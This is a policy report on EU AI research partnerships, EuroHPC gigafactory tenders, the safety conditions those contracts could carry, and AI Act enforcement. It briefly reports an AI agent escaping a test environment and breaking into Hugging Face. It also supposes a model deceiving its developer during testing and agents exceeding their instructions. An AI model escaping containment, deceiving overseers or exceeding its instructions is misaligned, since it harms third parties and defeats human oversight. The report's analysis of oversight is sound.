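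Suppose a project on warehouse robots costs €10 million, of which the EU pays €8 million and companies pay €2 million in direct co-financing. The companies also report spending €20 million on their own robot research, which counts as indirect co-financing. Leverage is 22 divided by 8, or €2.75 for each public euro. But if the companies would have spent €19 million of their €22 million anyway, only €3 million is additional, or about 38 cents for each public euro.

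Official figures often blur this difference. The European Commission's 2024 factsheet *Performance of European Partnerships* treats money from other sources as investment that the EU contribution "generated" and uses it directly to calculate leverage. The Commission advises caution because the partners report the figures themselves. Better reporting would not solve the larger problem, though, because a company's accounts don't show what it would have spent without the partnership.

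### The auditors' figures for three AI partnerships

The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) covers the robotics partnership SPARC, the big data partnership and their successor, the ADR Partnership. The amounts in the table are the auditors', and the ratios and shares are recalculated from them. All the private money is indirect.

| Partnership | Public money | Private money | Private euros per public euro | Public share |
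|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics, target | €0.7bn | €2.1bn | 3.0 | 25% |
| Robotics, outcome | €0.7bn | €2.5bn | 3.6 | 22% |
| Big data, target | €0.5bn | €2.0bn | 4.0 | 20% |
| Big data, outcome | €0.4bn | €2.3bn | 5.8 | 15% |
| ADR, target | €1.3bn | €1.3bn | 1.0 | 50% |

The auditors' table wrongly gives the target public share for big data as 25%. The €0.5 billion of public money is 20% of the €2.5 billion total, and rounding could raise that to 22% at most. The auditors may have divided the public money by the private money instead of by the total, which does give 25%.

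Rounding matters more for the big data outcome, where the true ratio could be anywhere from 5.0 to 6.7 rather than 5.8. The ratio is also high partly because the EU spent less than planned. If the EU had paid the full €0.5 billion and companies had still reported €2.3 billion, the ratio would have been 4.6. A partnership's leverage can therefore rise because it receives less public money.

The ADR Partnership has a slightly larger public budget than its two predecessors combined, but its target for private investment is about a third of theirs. The auditors concluded that this contradicts the EU's aim of attracting more private money to AI. The lower target could still be better if companies met it with new spending, because much of the €4.8 billion that the older partnerships reported may have gone to research that companies had already planned.

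### Why the private billions prove little

The industry associations estimated private investment from an anonymised survey, and the European Court of Auditors could not determine how reliable the estimates were. The Commission and the associations both reported that the two older partnerships had met their targets, but by the time of the audit the Commission had not evaluated either partnership after it ended.

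If a survey is anonymous, an auditor cannot compare a company's answer with its accounts or ask which projects the answer covers. Two companies may each count the full cost of the same joint project without anyone noticing. The associations also had a reason to count generously, because they had set out to bring in €4.1 billion.

Even a perfect survey of spending would not establish additionality, which is how much of the spending happened because of the public money. A robot maker with 200 research engineers would have continued developing robots in 2016 without SPARC, yet the engineers' salaries could count if their work fitted the agenda. Since members help write the agenda, it is likely to include work they have already planned, as apparently happened with some work in the Innovative Medicines Initiative.

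Evaluators can better estimate what direct grants added by comparing applicants that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. If both groups spend about the same on research over the next three years, the grants added little. The effect of indirect money is harder to test. Members could give an independent auditor their research budgets before the agenda comes out, and the auditor could later compare changes in those budgets with changes at similar companies outside the partnership. This comparison would be imperfect, since companies that join may already be growing faster, but far more informative than an anonymous total.

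### Who paid for the projects, and how many there were

The figures on direct co-financing are more reliable because they come from the grants. According to the European Court of Auditors, the EU paid 91% of project costs in the robotics partnership and 85% in the big data partnership. The EU share averaged 78% across Horizon 2020, which funded both partnerships, and 74% across the programme's AI projects. For each public euro, participants therefore added about 10 cents in robotics and 18 cents in big data, compared with 28 cents across Horizon 2020. Involving companies in planning the calls did not bring more of their money into the projects.

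This does not show that companies were unwilling to pay, because the European Commission sets the funding rate for each type of grant before anyone applies. It normally covers all the costs of early-stage research and a smaller share of companies' costs when the work is closer to the market. In its published reply to the auditors, the Commission said that most AI technologies were at a stage where its grants covered 100% of costs. It had also begun to test a 60% rate for some later-stage projects.

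For safety research, high leverage can be a bad sign. If no single company would pay for a test for dangerous behaviour, the test needs a full grant, so its leverage would be zero even though all of the work would be additional. A warehouse robot that companies had been planning for years could have high leverage and no additionality. Officials who have to show high leverage therefore have a reason to fund the robot instead of the test.

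The partnerships also planned only a small part of the EU's AI research. Grants planned with them made up about 14% of AI grants under Horizon 2020, and about 15% under Horizon Europe by the end of 2022. These shares are approximate because the European Court of Auditors identified AI grants by searching project titles for terms such as "machine learning".

That larger group included some of the safety research. The EU granted €7.4 million for 2022 to 2025 to ELSA, a research network on secure and safe AI. ELSA is one of a set of networks that the Commission did not plan with the partnerships, and its grant was the smallest of the four that the auditors list under Horizon Europe. Anyone who judges the EU's AI safety research only by the ADR Partnership would miss ELSA.

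### The Commission's reply and the ministers' answer

The European Commission replied that direct co-financing was marginal compared with indirect investment by industry. It expected the ADR Partnership to achieve leverage similar to that of its two predecessors and planned to track this through Adra's reports. To match the robotics partnership's ratio, €1.3 billion of public money would have to bring in about €4.6 billion, more than three times what Adra envisaged in its memorandum with the European Commission (2021).

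The auditors had recommended that, by the end of 2025, the Commission label AI spending consistently across the EU budget and set measurable targets and indicators for AI. The Commission rejected both recommendations. It argued that the EU institutions had agreed to track spending on climate, biodiversity and gender equality, and that adding AI would mean more paperwork for everyone who receives EU money. It also thought that AI indicators might not stay relevant because the technology changes so fast.

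The lack of a common label already makes the public side of the ratio unclear. The auditors counted €1.4 billion of AI grants for 2021 and 2022, while the Commission counted more than €3 billion. The auditors searched the titles of signed grants for key terms, whereas the Commission used a newer labelling system that picks up the use of AI across Horizon Europe. For the same amount of private money, leverage would be less than half as high on the Commission's count as on the auditors'.

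The Commission has a better case on indicators, because a benchmark score can lose its meaning within months. But a count of serious flaws that developers have fixed would not go out of date in the same way, because the Commission could update the tests and keep the indicator.

The Commission accepted a recommendation to follow up on results after projects end, and planned a questionnaire one to four years after each grant. A project on cybersecurity for self-driving cars, one of the auditors' cases, shows why this is necessary. Its plan for using its results grew from about eight pages to 117, but no commercial product followed, and the Commission had no evidence that anyone had continued the work.

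EU economy and finance ministers gave their view on 5 November 2024 in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024). They leaned towards the Commission's position on labelling, and wanted more effort to go into commercialising results than into monitoring. They were closer to the auditors on indicators, agreeing that the EU needs measurable targets and inviting the Commission to assess the need for AI-specific indicators. They also asked the Commission to report on its progress with the auditors' recommendations. They argued for better indicators on grounds of competitiveness, so the Commission could do everything they asked and still end up measuring sales and patents.

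### What the 2025 evaluation added

The auditors had no results for the ADR Partnership, but the European Commission published some in its interim evaluation on 30 April 2025. By the end of 2023 the EU had committed €606.5 million to the partnership's projects, and participants had added €54.0 million. Adra's side had also reported €144.6 million of additional activities, the current name for work that partners pay for themselves. Participants' direct contributions therefore came to 9 cents for each euro the EU committed, or 33 cents with the additional activities included.

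The direct figure is the same as for ordinary Horizon Europe grants outside the partnerships. The total was the lowest among the ten co-programmed partnerships with published figures. The next lowest, for the partnership on zero-emission road transport, was €2.40. These ratios count money from universities and other participants as well as companies, so the private contribution is smaller.

The 33 cents is too harsh a measure of Adra's members, for two reasons:

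- **Different periods.** The additional activities cover only 2021 and 2022, but the EU money runs to the end of 2023. If members spent as much in 2023 as in an average earlier year, the total would be about 45 cents.
- **Promises against costs.** The EU money includes everything in signed grants, even for work that has not started, whereas additional activities count only once a partner has paid for them.

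The missing year cannot explain the whole gap, because the manufacturing partnership had the same year missing and still reported about €6.

Comparing members' spending with their own target is fairer. By the end of 2022, about 16% of the partnership's nine and a half years had passed, and members had reported 11% of their €1.3 billion target. They were behind a steady pace but could still catch up. The Commission had committed nearly half of its share by the end of 2023, so if members fall far short, it may have little money left to withhold by the time this becomes clear.

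#### Uncertified money

The results of other partnerships depend heavily on whether additional activities are counted. With them, co-programmed partnerships as a group reached €3.36 for each EU euro, compared with 15 cents from direct co-financing. Joint undertakings and similar bodies reached €1.46. Outside auditors must certify additional activities in joint undertakings, but nobody certifies them in co-programmed partnerships. The European Commission acknowledges that very little is known about these activities, including whether several partners report the same one or pay for it with other EU money.

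The higher figure comes from the partnerships with weaker checks. This does not prove that partners exaggerated, since the two kinds of partnership work in different industries and use different grants. But the European Commission's own figures also vary widely. Less than six months earlier, its factsheet had put the ratio for co-programmed partnerships at €1.39. Different reporting periods may explain some of the gap, but neither figure is reliable enough to show that a partnership works.

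#### Better monitoring, slowly

ERA-LEARN's *European Partnerships in the Interim Evaluation of Horizon Europe* reports that the evaluators wanted all partnerships to use a common monitoring system from their launch and to make a full list of members public, so that outsiders can check whether partners contribute what they should. Adra already publishes its members, but what each one contributes to the ADR Partnership is not public.

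The consultancy Technopolis Group led the supporting study on digital technology and industry, which includes a separate report on the ADR Partnership. The study's summary credits partnerships with building trust and lowering investment risks, but also finds that large multi-year projects often struggle to adapt when the technology changes. It lists too little work on standards as one barrier to using the results. For safety, this finding is more useful than any of the leverage ratios, because standards are one of the main ways a test developed in a laboratory reaches companies outside the project.

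The Commission has also followed up on the auditors' request to monitor its AI plan by commissioning progress reports from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD presented one of these reports to officials from the member states in June 2025. The monitoring is meant to track national AI strategies, investment and the use of AI. It may provide better totals, but these cannot show what a partnership added.

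More data should come from the Commission's monitoring report on partnerships, which appears every two years. Partnerships have to take part, and the third edition was planned for 2026, according to ERA-LEARN's *What is the Biennial Monitoring Report and how do partnerships contribute?*

### Indicators that would show a safety effect

A safety indicator has to measure a change in what developers do or in how their systems behave. The table lists four possible indicators, each with the closest data that the EU collects or plans to collect.

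| Indicator | What to count | How it could mislead | Closest EU data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations adopted | Developers outside the project that run its test before release, and releases they delay or change as a result | A developer may run the test and ignore the result | Use of EU-funded testing facilities for AI |
| Flaws found and fixed | Serious flaws reported, the share fixed and the time taken | Trivial flaws can inflate the count | None that the Commission names |
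| Standards | Requirements in published standards that come from a project | A company's input may weaken a standard | Share of ADR projects that give input to regulation and certification |
| Human oversight | Planted mistakes that supervisors catch with and without a new method | A trial may be easier than real work | None that the Commission names |

These counts should also exclude results that would have happened without the public money. For example, a €5 million project might develop a test that detects when AI agents exceed their instructions. Suppose four developers use it and find 30 serious flaws, 18 of which their own tests had already caught. If they fix nine of the 12 new flaws, the project has cost about €560,000 for each additional serious flaw fixed. Officials could compare that figure with those of other safety projects, but one flaw that lets an agent break into a hospital's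 network may matter more than the other eight combined. An independent reviewer should therefore rate how serious each flaw is.

Nobody appears to collect the first two indicators for the ADR Partnership. In its reply to the auditors, the European Commission says it counts scientific publications and patents from Horizon Europe projects. In a separate digital programme, it counts investment in AI testing facilities, their use and the resulting uptake of AI. Heavy use of a testing facility is a good sign, but it doesn't show why companies go there, which may be to make a robot faster.

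Contributions to standards would be the easiest results to measure first. In a 2027 call for the partnership, listed by CORDIS, robotics projects are asked for "concrete contributions to relevant open standards" and for guidance on certification, partly to build trust in the safe use of AI. Every applicant must also set aside time for joint work with Adra. The partnership could ask each project which requirement it contributed to and whether the final standard includes that requirement.

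The partnership has also had staff who could gather such answers. Adra-e, an EU-funded project, supports the Commission, Adra and the research projects, according to CORDIS's *AI, Data and Robotics ecosystem*, and the Commission told the auditors that it monitors the partnership's projects partly through Adra-e. For the other indicators, the easiest step would be to add two questions to the questionnaire that research teams receive after their grants end, asking which developers use their test and what those developers have fixed because of it. Many teams would not know, because a developer that downloads a free test has no duty to report what it found.

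## Attaching safety conditions to computing power and grants

Developers can use a free safety test without reporting the results, but a supplier of something they need can require the report as a condition of supply. Computing power is the obvious thing for a public body to supply, because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips for weeks and few organisations own that many. A body that pays for the chips can write safety testing into the contract and cut off a developer that refuses, whereas an advisory forum can only recommend testing.

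Safety conditions on public computing power work only if meeting them costs the developer less than the public offer saves. Suppose a start-up needs €10 million of computing time and a public centre provides it for free. The start-up will probably accept safety tests that cost €300,000 and delay its work by two weeks. A company that pays the market rate at the same centre saves nothing, so the same tests give it a reason to rent chips from a provider that doesn't require them.

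### EuroHPC and its 19 AI centres

The EU buys computing power through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). Its members are the EU, the participating countries (mostly EU member states) and a few industry associations, including the European Technology Platform for high-performance computing and the Big Data Value Association, which co-founded Adra. The Commission, representing the EU, casts half the votes on the Governing Board, and the participating countries share the other half. The associations advise but do not vote, so companies that sell or rent out chips could not vote down a safety condition.

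EuroHPC JU has 19 "AI factories" in 16 European countries. These are supercomputing centres with staff who help companies and researchers use them. Together with 13 smaller "antennas", they make up a network worth €2.6 billion. Researchers, start-ups and small firms apply for computing time through EuroHPC's calls and normally pay nothing for research and innovation work.

A safety condition would influence these users most, since few of them could afford the same computing time commercially. But they are unlikely to build the most dangerous models there. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) describes the most advanced AI factories as capable of developing "mainly middle-range AI models".

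### The gigafactory offer

That regulation extended EuroHPC's mandate to AI gigafactories in January 2026. It gives the EU two ways to support a site:

- **Investment.** The EU pays up to 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure and owns that share for at least five years.
- **Purchase.** The EU commits to buying computing time of up to the same value, also over at least five years.

Participating countries must contribute at least as much money as the EU. The consortium that builds the site pays for everything else, including running costs.

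EuroHPC JU's 2025 discussion slides proposed grants of up to 35% of the computing investment, with purchases as an alternative. The July 2026 call for tenders uses only purchases. This suits safety conditions better than a grant paid in advance, because public payments start when a site opens and continue for five years. EuroHPC could still withhold money from an operator that broke its contract in the third year.

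The European Commission wants €10 billion of public money to attract €20 billion of private investment in seven AI gigafactories, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the seven sites into two sizes and count chips in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022.

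| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU money at opening, per site | €100m | €200m |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU money for expansion, per site | Up to €400m | Up to €800m |
| Minimum power after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |

Only the opening phase has firm funding, with €1 billion from the EU and at least as much from the member states. This is about a fifth of the advertised €10 billion, and the rest depends largely on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. Bidders still have to submit a binding plan for the expansion.

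The 17% cap also makes the full amount hard to reach. To receive the maximum of €1 billion, a large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing infrastructure. The Commission estimates that a whole site would cost "at least" €4–5 billion.

#### The bids by December 2026

Eighteen member states are taking part, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Haeck (2026) reports in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest sites.

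EuroHPC JU had already moved the bidding deadline from 12 November to 3 December when national budgets caused a further delay for medium sites. A consortium can bid only if the host country has committed money. Countries that had not finished their 2026 budgets could commit provisionally, but EuroHPC JU required a firm commitment six weeks before the deadline. On 5 November it gave countries more time and moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027, but kept 3 December for large sites, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). For technical reasons, anyone who had already drafted or submitted a bid for either size of site had to enter it again.

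The deadline for large sites has just passed, and the call notice does not give the number of bids. EuroHPC JU (2026) planned to select the winners in early 2027 and expected the sites to begin operating within 18 months. On that schedule, the first sites would open in the second half of 2028, and the medium sites may well open later.

The slow start weakens the EU's position on safety. With 20 competing offers, it could add demanding conditions, but after extending its deadline twice, it is likely to worry about scaring off the few interested consortia.

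### Which conditions exist

The table lists what a site must do under the regulation's gigafactory article and the tender's minimum requirements and award criteria. Each winner also signs a framework contract, which may add detail.

| Condition | Is it there? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Yes | Cybersecurity, physical protection, and keeping the site's core data in the EU |
| User screening | Yes | All users of the site, including the customers of cloud companies that rent part of it |
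| Audit | Partly | The equipment, and how users spend the EU's share of computing time |
| Model evaluation | No | Nothing on testing a model for dangerous capabilities |
| AI incident reporting | No | Nothing on reporting harmful or unexpected behaviour by a model |

#### Security and screening

The strictest conditions protect the site from outsiders. Only people working inside the EU may run its critical systems, and the bidder must show how it will keep foreign governments from using their own laws to access the data. Sites that handle sensitive work, such as defence-related research, need extra protection.

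The screening rule is unusually broad. Even if a large cloud company rents thousands of chips and resells the time, the operator must make sure that somebody screens the final users. An access agreement with a user from outside the EU needs prior approval from a public governance body if it might threaten the EU's security, interests or autonomy. This body, which consists of the Commission and the countries that fund the site, also monitors what types of users the site has.

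Screening focuses more on who the user is than on what the user is building. A European company with clean ownership could train a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks, and the screening rule would not require anyone to test it. Still, the rule is useful for safety because it requires the operator to know who all its users are. A safety condition could add questions about the model to the same procedure.

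#### Two audits and a speed test

EuroHPC has a technical audit done before a site opens and another after it expands, to check that the promised equipment is in place and working. The hosting entity must also send the Governing Board an audit report and data on the use of the EU's computing time by 31 January each year. These checks would show whether an operator had installed too few chips or given the EU less time than it had paid for, but not whether a model was dangerous.

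The tender contains benchmarks that use AI models such as Llama 3.1 405B, but they measure how fast the site trains and runs those models. One target is for a chatbot to begin its answer in under two seconds, and the score does not depend on whether the answer helps someone build a weapon.

Bidders can earn some points for offering public users safety tools, such as "guardrails" (filters that block harmful requests or answers) and tools for checking compliance with the AI Act. These tools share a category with ready-made models and other services, and the whole category is worth 6.25 out of 100 points in the final ranking. A bidder could win without strong safety tools, and a site that has them does not have to make its commercial customers use them.

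#### The Commission's promise

According to ABC News, the Commission has said that AI products from the growing network will "follow EU standards on data protection, safety, security and ethics". The tender supports this by requiring compliance with the AI Act and EU data protection law. Developers must already follow those laws where they apply, so attaching this condition to public funding adds little.

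The same goes for incidents. EU cybersecurity law already makes many data centre operators report serious attacks and failures, but if a model deceived its developer during a test and the site kept running normally, the operator would probably have nothing to report under those rules.

EuroHPC has a legal opening to go further. Under the Council of the European Union's regulation, the Governing Board sets the conditions for using the EU's share of computing time, which seems to leave room for a testing requirement. For the commercial share, the contract with the operator must provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the EU to protect its strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. A model that could attack power grids plausibly threatens that security, but an operator might dispute whether the clause covers a model that manipulates its users.

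### A small site by frontier standards

The EU's bargaining power also depends on how its sites compare with what developers already have. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, has 946 megawatts of IT power. It belongs to the developer of the Grok models.

A current high-end Nvidia chip draws roughly 2 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers and network. On that assumption:

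- 100,000 current chips would draw about 200 MW, or 21% of Colossus 2.
- The tender's minimum for a large site is 150 MW, or 16% of Colossus 2.
- All seven sites at their minimum would have 930 MW, slightly less than Colossus 2 alone.

A site can also count as having "100,000 chips" with far fewer physical chips. EuroHPC JU counts one chip in Nvidia's newest listed system, Vera Rubin, as 7.26 H100-equivalents, so about 13,800 of them would be enough. At an assumed 3 kilowatts each, they would draw about 41 MW, or 4% of Colossus 2's power. The tender lets bidders justify a lower power minimum, so such a site might qualify, although bids with more computing power score more points.

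Even the smallest version of a gigafactory would be a big improvement for European universities and start-ups, since JUPITER, the most powerful existing AI factory, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. But a company that already runs a site the size of Colossus 2 has little reason to accept conditions in return for time on a much smaller one. The gap in size may have widened by the time the gigafactories open in 2028 or later.

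*Built for Purpose?* (2025), a study by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, identifies leading AI labs such as OpenAI, xAI and Google as the only users that can generate the very heavy workloads these sites are meant to attract. Europe had one such lab, Mistral, which now runs its own data centre in Paris, one of the EU's largest for AI. So the developers whose models most need testing can also most easily do without the EU's computers.

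### Open Future and the Commission on the market-driven model

The tender describes the gigafactories as "predominantly industrial, market-driven". Public authorities buy some of the computing time, and the operator must find customers for the rest. Open Future, a European think tank, fears that these customers will include the companies Europe is trying to depend on less. Data centre operators in Europe already lease much of their new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because contracts with large customers pay back the investment faster.

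The gigafactory rules similarly let large cloud companies rent part of a site, run it themselves and sell services that do not have to meet the rules on European control. Open Future also argues that the EU is steering AI development by building for demand that does not exist yet. If European companies turn out to need smaller or more specialised systems, the public will have paid for the wrong kind of computing.

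The Commission warned in a June 2026 report to the European Parliament that relying on American cloud and AI providers exposes European data to foreign access and could interrupt important services. Electricity in the EU can also cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, so private investors may not build large computing sites without help. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, calls access to computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity". The EU lowers the investors' risk by promising to buy computing time in advance, without having to build the sites itself.

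The Commission has the better argument on financing, since the public side has committed €2 billion to a €30 billion plan. The Commission also requires bidders to show how they will bring in more European customers over time. But Open Future has identified the main difficulty for both safety and sovereignty. An operator that gets half its income from one cloud company will hesitate to impose a test the company dislikes. EuroHPC would have to write the condition into every operator's contract so that a customer could not avoid it by moving from a site in Spain to one in Germany.

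### Ethics checks on research grants

Unlike the gigafactory contracts, research grants already come with a check on what the recipient plans to build. Applicants for Horizon Europe money, including those in ADR Partnership calls, fill in an ethics self-assessment that includes questions about AI. If a proposal raises serious concerns, independent ethics experts examine it before the Commission signs the grant. They can require changes, such as appointing an outside ethics adviser, and the Commission can check during the project that the team has made them. A team that breaks its ethics obligations can lose part or all of its grant.

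This is closer to a safety condition than anything in the gigafactory tender, because independent people look at the research and money is at stake. It has three weaknesses for advanced AI:

- **Timing.** The experts mainly judge a plan, but some of a model's dangerous abilities may only become apparent after training.
- **Subject.** The checks grew out of concerns such as consent, privacy and discrimination. They do not include a standard test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.
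- **Reach.** The European Commission's model grant agreement is a contract with the organisations that sign it. A company that later builds a product on the project's published model has not signed anything.

The Commission could hold back the final payment on grants for powerful models until an outside team has tested the finished system. Unlike a longer questionnaire, this would address the problems with when the checks happen and what they examine. It would not cover companies that never received a grant.

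### A condition that could work

A safety condition for computing time needs four parts: a trigger, a test, an assessor and a consequence. The figures below are illustrative.

**Trigger.** The condition would apply once a developer has used 7.2 million H100-equivalent hours on one model, which is the same as 10,000 H100s running for 30 days. An H100 working at about 40% of its top speed performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and 30 days is about 2.6 million seconds. Multiplied together, this gives:

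10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁵ operations

The AI Act uses the same threshold to presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A large gigafactory with the minimum capacity could reach it in three days if it used all of that capacity for one model. Operators can easily measure the computing hours, since they need them for billing. To stop developers from splitting a training run between sites or subsidiaries, EuroHPC would have to add up each model's hours across all seven sites, and developers would have to declare any training done elsewhere.

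The trigger would miss a developer that adapts a powerful existing model for cyberattacks, because this needs little computing power. Users should therefore also state on the screening form whether they plan to work on cyberattack abilities.

Before releasing the model, the developer would submit it for tests of specific dangers, such as whether it can break into a company's network or exceeds its instructions when working as an agent. Before training starts, EuroHPC would publish the pass marks and what the tests cover, but keep the questions secret. After release, the developer would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

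The operator should not do the testing, because it earns money from the developer. EuroHPC runs computers and has no particular expertise in dangerous models, so it could pay a university laboratory or a government testing institute to do it. One worked example in the tender uses a price of €2.50 per chip-hour. At that price, 7.2 million hours would cost €18 million, and a 3% charge would raise €540,000 for testing. For projects that get computing time free, EuroHPC would have to pay the same amount from its own budget.

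The threat of cutting off computing time is weak once training is over, because the developer can copy the model and leave. A deposit would still give the developer a reason to comply. A developer with an €18 million bill might pay an extra 10%, or €1.8 million, and get it back once the model passes the safety check or the developer fixes the fault. Users who get computing time for free could lose future access and be charged for what they have used. EuroHPC also needs a penalty for operators that ignore the rule. Its draft hosting agreement for supercomputers (EuroHPC JU, 2022) is a precedent, with sections on damages and on ending the contract.

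The easiest place to start is the EU's own share of computing time. Under the 2026 regulation, the EU can give free time to European projects that build open frontier models, which are very capable models that the EU wants to make widely available. The testing requirement suits these projects because they save the full market price of the computing time, and because nobody can reliably recall a model after others have downloaded it. The Governing Board could include the requirement in the rules of the competition that selects the projects.

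Extending the condition to commercial customers would be harder. Changing the contract terms now would be unfair to companies that have already bid, and might mean restarting the tender. EuroHPC would have a better opportunity in the contracts for the expansion phase, which it can sign only after the next EU budget is in place. Even then, a frontier developer could avoid the test by training its model outside the EU, for example in Texas.

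## Connecting the platform to binding regulation

The EU AI Act covers every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (amended text compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A developer that trains a model in Texas is therefore still covered if it offers the model to European customers.

### The AI Act's duties and the AI Office's powers

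Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, and have a policy on copyright. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough for their misuse or failure to do harm across the EU. The European Commission (2024) summarised these duties when it invited people to help write a code of practice. The developer must:

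- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies.

The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Office's powers over models, and the table compares them with what a platform like Adra can do.

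| | Platform | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Can ask its members | Can demand them, and fine a developer for a false answer |
| Testing | Can test what developers offer | Can demand access to the model |
| Changes | Can recommend them | Can order them, or take the model off the market |
| Penalty | Can expel a member | Can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

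The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. For developers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is the fixed sum of €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of its turnover.

When it tests a model, the European Commission can ask for much more access than a customer has. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, it can request source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot see which questions the testers ask. The testers may be outside experts working on the Commission's behalf.

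If the danger is urgent, the Commission can block a model's release before opening formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage, so a dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule would be a difficult case.

### What applies in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Developers replace their best models every few months, so this later deadline now applies to few of the most capable models.

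The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office has also set up a complaint form, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model.

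#### What the July 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began, through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It left the four duties for systemic-risk models alone but changed much around them:

- **Products built on models.** The AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities can ask it to look into a case and must get an answer within four months.
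- **Inspections.** For these systems, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income, about €2.7 million a day for the developer with €20 billion.
- **Delay.** The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI inside regulated products they start in August 2028.
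- **Codes of practice.** The Commission can no longer turn a code of practice into binding rules by approving it in an implementing act.

The inspection powers are of limited use for advanced AI. They cover the chatbot but not the model it runs on, and they apply only within the EU, while many frontier developers do their research in the United States. To examine the model itself, the Office has to rely on documents and on the access it can demand.

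A larger gap concerns what happens before a model is released. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear whether a developer has to report an accident with an unreleased model. The legal case for requiring a report would be stronger if the same model were already on sale in Europe.

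### How a thousand people wrote the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not explain how. The Commission therefore had a multi-stakeholder group write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as an aid until standards bodies produce technical standards.

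This was the closest the EU came to a technology platform that writes safety rules backed by law. Thirteen independent experts wrote the drafts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should organise itself to do so. One chair was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who had warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI.

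The drafting took just over nine months:

- **30 September 2024:** nearly 1,000 people attend the opening plenary, held online, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).
- **14 November 2024:** the chairs publish the first draft.
- **19 December 2024:** the second draft follows five weeks later.
- **March 2025:** the third draft comes out, about a month late. Participants have until 30 March to comment.
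- **10 July 2025:** the Commission publishes the final text, more than two months after the 2 May deadline.

By the end, more than 1,400 stakeholders had taken part in 18 working group meetings and plenaries and sent in over 1,600 responses. They included companies, academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups. The AI Office gave these figures to participants, and CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, reported them.

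The European Commission said in its call for participants that it would also invite developers to separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round, because the Code was mainly addressed to them. It promised to be open about these discussions, for example by sharing the minutes with all participants.

Such workshops make sense because someone who has never trained a frontier model may write a rule that sounds strict but cannot be carried out. A developer will explain the problem more freely to four chairs than to a thousand people. But a developer can also exaggerate how hard a rule is to follow, and people outside the room cannot correct the claim if they never learn what the developer said.

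### The safety chapter

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only developers of systemic-risk models need the third, which contains ten commitments. The most important ones require a developer to:

- write a safety framework that sets out in advance which levels of risk it will accept, and what it will do if a model goes past them
- examine four named risks for every such model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people
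- go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable
- have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none
- protect the weights from theft
- send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release
- report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A serious cybersecurity breach has to be reported within five.

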